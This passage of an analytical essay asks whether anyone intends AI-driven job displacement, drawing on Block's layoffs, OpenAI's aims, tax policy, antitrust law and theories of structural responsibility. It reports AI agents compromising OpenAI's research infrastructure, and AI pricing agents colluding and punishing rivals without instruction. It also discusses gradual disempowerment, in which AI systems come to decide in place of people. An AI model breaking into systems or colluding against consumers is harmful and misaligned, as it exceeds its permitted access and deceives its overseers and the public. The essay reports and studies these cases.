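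That standard doesn't rule out people as agents, even though physics could in principle predict everything they do, because the comparison has to be with explanations that people can actually use. Nobody can predict from the movement of atoms that a guest will complain about her bill, but knowing what she wants makes this easy. In the layoff trap, however, we can work out what the sector will do from what each firm wants. If an economy became so complicated that nobody could follow its firms' incentives, but "capital seeks to grow" still predicted in detail what would happen next, Dennett would have a case for calling the economy an agent.

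Individual incentives can explain some behavior that looks like evidence of a collective aim. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to. Suppose two hotels would each charge $100 a night if they competed only once, but their pricing programs settle on $120. If each program has learned that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow, its own reward over many nights is enough to explain the higher price.

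Shared rules and selection can be just as misleading. If all seven firms cut their support teams in the same month, a new tax may have taken effect, or they may all have received the same software update. If firms with large support teams disappear from an industry, their competitors may simply have taken their customers. If the firms begin to limit the losses they impose on one another, they may have secretly agreed to do so, or the same investment fund may have bought most of their shares. An investigator would have to rule out each of these explanations before attributing the change to capital.

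Forecasting would be a fairer test than explaining events afterwards. Suppose two teams predict how fast support employment will fall in each of 50 industries over the next three years. Both have records of firms' costs, openings and closures, and of the laws that apply to them. One team also assumes that capital pursues its own growth, and states in advance how this changes each forecast. If that team were reliably more accurate, and nobody could get the same improvement by adding a missing incentive, selection effect or rule, that would be a serious reason to believe that capital had an aim of its own.

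## Where people do intend the outcome

Some AI companies publish their aims. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says it will try to build such systems. Its stated mission is for them to benefit everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported strong progress towards its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it had already reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

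These statements count against the claim that no one intends AI to take over people's work. On the three conditions taken from Curren (foresight, effort and power), OpenAI comes close to intending AGI as it defines it. It regards AGI as a real possibility and works hard to build it, but only success would show that it has the power to do so.

### Outperforming people and displacing them

An AI system can outperform people without displacing them. Suppose a system handles 20 support calls an hour and a person handles 10. If the system is scarce and costs $60 an hour, each call costs $3, and a person can earn up to $30 an hour taking calls. If the system costs $3 an hour, each call costs 15 cents, and a person can earn at most $1.50 an hour. The system is twice as fast in both cases, so the difference comes from its price. A builder that plans for AI to be both better than people and very cheap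 is therefore much closer to planning displacement than one that plans only for it to be better.

OpenAI predicts in *Built for broad benefit* that the human role will become more important as AI improves, because people will set direction and apply judgment. The company also wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figures for the work its agents do measure how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

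But a role can become more important while fewer people have it. If ten supervisors direct work that once employed 1,000 people, each supervisor matters more than any of the 1,000 did. OpenAI's prediction is therefore compatible with structural displacement, and it gives little indication of how many people will direct the work.

Philosophers have long asked how finely we can separate an aim from its consequences. In Philippa Foot's well-known 1967 example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him blow him up with dynamite to avoid drowning. They can hardly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect, because the two are too close to separate.

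A vendor that offers a hotel chain a system to do the work of 400 support staff can't plausibly call the end of those people's support work a side effect. It is less clear that the vendor intends their unemployment, because the chain could give them other jobs. It is less clear still that the vendor intends a lasting fall in people's share of work across the economy, since that also depends on other employers and on governments. The case that someone intended an outcome gets weaker as more decisions by other people lie between their aim and that outcome.

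### Jack Dorsey and the 4,000 jobs at Block

Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, has been unusually direct about cutting staff. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published in February 2026, he announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000 because a much smaller team with AI tools could "do more and do it better". He thought most companies were late to realize this and expected the majority to make similar changes within a year. He said he would rather get there "on our own terms than be forced into it reactively".

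Block's leaders deliberately worked out how few people the company needed. According to Fortune (2026), they asked how few could keep the service running, then how few could satisfy regulators, and then how few could keep the company's promises to investors and rebuild it around AI. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that they had also weighed a single "bold, decisive" restructuring against an alternative.

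Competition had not yet forced Block to cut staff, and the pressure Dorsey described was still to come. The company made $1.71 billion in operating income in 2025, and its gross profit in the last quarter was 24 per cent higher than a year earlier. A manager who cuts staff because he expects his rivals to do so makes it more likely that they will. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Block's shares rose by nearly 18 per cent the day after the layoffs. This showed other chief executives that investors would reward such cuts. Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies start such a trend, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit".

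It is less clear how much of the cut was due to AI. Dorsey acknowledged that it was partly a reaction to overhiring during the pandemic, while Ahuja said she didn't think it was about bloat. She pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But the figure would have been about $1.2 million if Block had earned its forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion with its old workforce of 10,000. Most of the improvement comes from dividing by fewer people, so it can't show whether AI made those people unnecessary or they already were.

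By August, Dorsey was telling other businesses that they could copy the strategy, as Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. In November he introduced Builderlab, a platform that will sell Block's internal AI tools to other companies. The introduction came less than a week after a reported second round of layoffs, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026).

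The next table applies the three conditions to Dorsey.

| Outcome | Foresight | Effort | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block employs over 4,000 fewer people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies adopt Block's tools | Sees it as a real possibility | Yes, he is selling them | Some, but customers decide |
| Most companies make similar cuts | Predicts it | Some, since he recommends the strategy | Very little |
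| People's share of work falls across the economy | Possibly | No clear evidence | Almost none |

Dorsey plainly intended the first outcome, but it's less clear that he intended the last. Even if all 4,000 jobs were in the United States, they would be about one in 40,000 of the country's jobs, and Builderlab can make money from customers who keep all their staff. He also said at its launch that people would become "a lot more important". His case refutes the claim that job losses from AI happen without anyone deciding on them, but it doesn't show that anyone decided on the total.

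### Who chose the machines

Dorsey chose among existing tools, which other people had decided to develop. The historian David Noble studied an earlier decision of that kind in *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War.

Skilled machinists guided metal-cutting machine tools by hand, and engineers found two ways to automate the work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, somebody in an office calculated the movements and put them on tape, so the program no longer came from the machinist's skill.

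The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in the 1950s it bought machines for its contractors. Record-playback never had such a sponsor, and firms largely abandoned it. Noble argued that technical merit alone could not explain this. Managers favored numerical control partly because they expected it to move control of production from the shop floor to the office.

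A good technical objection is that the Air Force needed parts with curves too complicated for any machinist to cut reliably by hand, so there would have been nothing accurate to record. That justifies the choice for aircraft, but less clearly for ordinary workshops that made simpler parts. Noble found that the new machines still needed experienced operators to catch mistakes. So managers who had wanted to do without the machinists' judgment had foresight and made the effort, but had less power than they thought.

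We can easily overlook an early decision like this. Suppose both methods cost $100 per part at first, and public money brings numerical control down to $60. A workshop owner who buys it 20 years later may think only about saving $40 per part. If we explained the spread of the machines by aggregating such owners' choices, we would be right about every owner but would leave out the people who decided which method would become cheap. Explanations by selection also leave these people out.

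Model builders make similar decisions. They can focus more on systems that complete tasks alone or on systems that help people do them. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. The choice could affect employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll data that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly did the tasks, but not where it mostly helped people do them.

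### Taxes on workers and machines

Governments also influence which purchases are profitable. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

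Taxing labour more heavily than AI can cause automation that wastes money. Suppose a support worker would do an hour's work for $20 and an AI system would do it for $22. Without taxes, the hotel chain keeps the worker. If taxes add 30 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of the system, the worker costs $26 and the system $23.10, so the chain automates. It saves $2.90 an hour, but each hour's work now uses $2 more in resources than before.

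A hotel chain that rents AI deducts the vendor's fees from its taxable profit just as it deducts wages, so it gets no special tax treatment for buying equipment. But it pays no payroll tax on the system, and the data centre's owner can write off the machines quickly, which may lower the vendor's fees.

Hardly any of the legislators who wrote these rules were trying to reduce employment. Payroll taxes pay for pensions and health care, and governments let firms write off equipment quickly because they hope investment will create jobs. Congress made a full first-year write-off permanent in 2025, five years after Acemoglu and his co-authors published their estimates. A legislator who had read them had foresight and power, but was probably still trying to encourage investment. Like the lone model builder, such a legislator is easier to call responsible than an intending agent.

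### Whether a few dozen people could stop it

If only a few people can change course, we may doubt that competition could lead them to an outcome they don't want. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that "dozens of people" control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If AI systems are aligned, these people will have truthful, superhuman AI advisers to warn them of a catastrophe, so it is unclear why they would compete so hard that they lost control too.

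The objection is about whether competition, which pushes leaders to hand over control, is stronger than the self-interest that pushes them to keep it. Like Carl Shulman in the debate about Critch's story, the objector expects cooperation to be fairly easy. Another reason to expect this is that the leaders would be playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly.

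Repetition helps the two hotel chains cooperate. Each earns $10 million a year if both keep their staff. A chain that breaks an agreement to do so earns $11 million in the first year, but if the other responds by automating too, both earn $8 million from then on. The chain that broke the agreement gains $1 million once and loses $2 million in every later year. If the breach stayed hidden for three years, however, that chain would gain $3 million before it lost anything. And if the first chain to automate drove the other out of business, no one would be left to retaliate. Leaders in AI could cooperate easily if breaches were noticed quickly and rivals survived to respond, but they would have much more trouble if either condition failed.

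In a comment on the original paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related objection that relies less on cooperation. He expects powerful people to ask their AI advisers whether a proposed way of running a company or government would leave them powerless, and to reject it if so. Ordinary selfishness would then be enough for some people to keep their power. Like Christiano, he thinks the important question is who gets to spend the profits.

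Greenblatt also suspects that keeping people in control sets a company back only once, whereas his critics assume that it slows growth permanently. Suppose two companies double in size every year, and one loses three months making sure that its AI serves its owners. The other then stays 19 per cent larger. If the first company instead grew more slowly every year, the percentage gap would keep widening, as in the earlier example of a firm that gives up half its profit. Much of the disagreement depends on which effect to expect, and neither side has evidence about that.

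Kulveit's main reply is that it is wrong to picture a few people in control, because presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say over what it collects and can't spend the money as he likes. A government's AI might similarly serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge would only approve what it did.

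Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This objection seems right, and it makes the English monarchy a weaker example of gradual loss. It doesn't refute Kulveit's more general claim, because a formal title can still outlast the power it once carried.

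Defenders of the paper also argued that advice won't help leaders who can't act on it without falling behind competitors, or who don't want to act on it. As Critch had argued, a company that waits for its board to meet may lose to one that lets its AI decide. Greenblatt could answer that the owners can let their AI decide just as fast and still keep the proceeds. The problem of leaders who prefer flattering advice is harder for him to answer. An adviser that follows its client's wishes can't make the client use good judgment, and many people ignore accurate warnings about smoking.

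*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, so hundreds of senior people would have to agree. They distrust one another's values, and no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a promise. Companies also stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad. The author found this more convincing than expected, but still guessed that everyone being disempowered despite alignment being solved was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

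Much of the case for structural displacement is compatible with this objection. Elites could allow competition to take its course, and everyone else could lose influence as a result, without the elites explicitly seeking power. A support worker who has lost her job and her political influence won't be reassured that a few dozen people kept theirs. Those few dozen would foresee the outcome, have the power to prevent it, and be responsible for failing to act. They would not be working to bring it about, but that would change if they began trying to keep other people from regaining influence.

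### What a pause shows about compulsion

OpenAI has acknowledged that there may be problems it can't handle alone. In its charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. *Our principles* replaced some of the charter's tone with a more conciliatory and political one, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In that document, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding, which would require a joint decision it has no power to make by itself.

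OpenAI has also stopped some of its work unilaterally. According to Gear Live (2026), on 20 July 2026 the company shut down a service it uses for training, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, following an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that this second pause lasted two weeks.

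People who say that competition compels AI companies could mean that a company can never hold back, or that it can't hold back for long enough to change the outcome. A single pause refutes the first claim. A company that can stop for two weeks has some choice, and its managers can't blame the market for everything they do.

The second claim still holds. Suppose a builder is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A two-week pause uses up a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause would put it well behind. Operators could keep buying from its rivals during a pause, so employment would fall nearly as fast as it would without one. Only a much longer pause, or one that rivals chose to match, would be good evidence against this weaker form of compulsion.

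OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause, because agents that break into computer systems create legal and commercial risks for their developer. Displaced support workers create no such risk. The pause therefore shows that a leading builder will accept some delay to protect itself, but not whether any builder would do so to protect other people's jobs.

### When similar conduct becomes an agreement

Companies could achieve more by stopping together, but they would have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. It doesn't forbid firms from separately doing the same thing, so for more than a century judges have had to decide when similar conduct results from an agreement.

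Firms can coordinate without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose conditions on rival cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew what the others had received. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy on this evidence, although nobody had shown that the distributors discussed the request with one another.

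Similar conduct alone does not prove that firms agreed to act together. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that the large regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. Judges therefore look for other evidence, such as secret meetings or conduct that would have hurt each firm if the others had not joined in.

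Under that last test, a judge is more likely to suspect the firms in the layoff trap of conspiracy when they hold back than when they automate and make one another poorer. Automating 65 per cent of positions is best for each of the seven firms whatever the others do, so their all doing it is no evidence of an agreement. But if all seven stopped at 35 per cent, each would be giving up a gain of 0.045 per position, and a judge might well ask whether they had agreed to. An actual pact to limit automation could be illegal, since it might keep costs and prices high for customers. Builders that agreed to slow down together could face a similar question, which is another reason such agreements may need a government's permission.

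Legal scholars disagree about what to do when firms reach a harmful result without contacting each other. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order sellers in an industry with few firms to ignore what their rivals will do, because any competent manager takes it into account. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high in this way are choosing to do so, and that the law could punish them much as it punishes a cartel. Both were thinking of human managers, whom a court could question about their reasoning.

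### Prices that programs learn to raise

Pricing programs make the problem harder. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program was rewarded only for its own profit and couldn't communicate with the others. After a very large number of rounds, they charged well above the competitive price. They had also learned to punish cheating, which is how a cartel holds together. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both gradually returned to the high price.

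The number of rounds needed made it doubtful that this would happen in real markets. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer weakened that doubt in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), because language models have already learned a lot about business before they set their first price. Their pricing agents quickly reached high prices without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

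Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which ones had begun to use algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted algorithms. That fits collusion better than it fits each station simply getting better at pricing, though the researchers could not observe the software directly.

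American cases have mostly depended on what people did. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and used algorithms to carry out the agreement, so the software made no difference to their guilt. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, concerned landlords who supplied private data that helped set their competitors' rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using recent private data in this way.

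Firms' decisions were more separate in a case against several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests accused the hotels of overcharging with the help of pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels, finding that buying the same product from the same vendor was not enough to make them a conspiracy. Each hotel had bought the software independently and was free to ignore its recommendations, and the guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

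California has since made such claims easier to bring. A law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. Plaintiffs can also bring a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent conduct. The law doesn't prohibit high prices that programs reach separately, so it still largely doesn't cover the case Calvano and colleagues simulated.

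Still, firms come closer to intending these high prices than to intending structural displacement. A high price is a hotel's means of earning more, and people normally intend the means they choose. A manager who keeps a pricing program because it stops rivals from undercutting him meets all three conditions for intending his own high price. By contrast, he earns nothing from the fall in support employment at other hotel chains.

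### Responsibility when no one is the author

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young considers what people owe one another when many ordinary decisions add up to an injustice. She imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find anything affordable near her job. She finds a flat farther away, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. She may become homeless even though everyone she deals with is polite and obeys the law.

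Courts usually use what Young called a liability model, which assigns responsibility to the person whose wrongful act caused the harm. Nobody in Sandy's case fits that description. Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain the process shares responsibility. People meet this forward-looking responsibility by joining with others to change the rules, and having it doesn't mean they deserve blame.

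Young suggested four considerations for deciding how much each person should do. A model builder or a legislature has a lot of power over the process. Shareholders who gain from automated support have privilege, so they have more to spare. A support worker has an interest in changing things, which is why Young thought that even victims shared responsibility. A trade union or hotel association has collective ability, because it already has members and a way to act together.

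Critics object that this excuses the powerful, since a chief executive who dismisses 4,000 people would be "connected" to the result but not to blame for it, just like a guest who books the cheapest room. Martha Nussbaum raised a related problem in her foreword to the book. If responsibility only looks forward, someone who has a responsibility to help change an unjust process and does nothing for ten years still starts every year with a clean record. Nussbaum thought that person must at some point become guilty of failing to act.

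Young has a partial defence against Nussbaum's objection. She kept the liability model for people who commit identifiable wrongs, so an executive who lied to his staff or broke the law would still be to blame. She also worried that blame makes people defensive and leads them to argue about the past instead of organising. That is a sensible worry about political tactics, but it doesn't show that no one deserves blame, and Nussbaum's objection seems correct.

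Maeve McKeown's *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) keeps Young's insight without treating everyone alike. She calls a structural injustice "pure" if nobody could have foreseen it or has the power to correct it, "avoidable" if powerful groups could correct it but don't, and "deliberate" if they maintain it because they benefit. An injustice can therefore begin as pure and become deliberate while the same firms keep doing the same things. If operators cut their support teams before anyone understood the effect on other firms' sales, nobody would be to blame for the combined effect. If they later learned of it and their association paid lobbyists to defeat retraining for the displaced workers, to keep support staff cheap and easy to replace, they would be maintaining the injustice deliberately.
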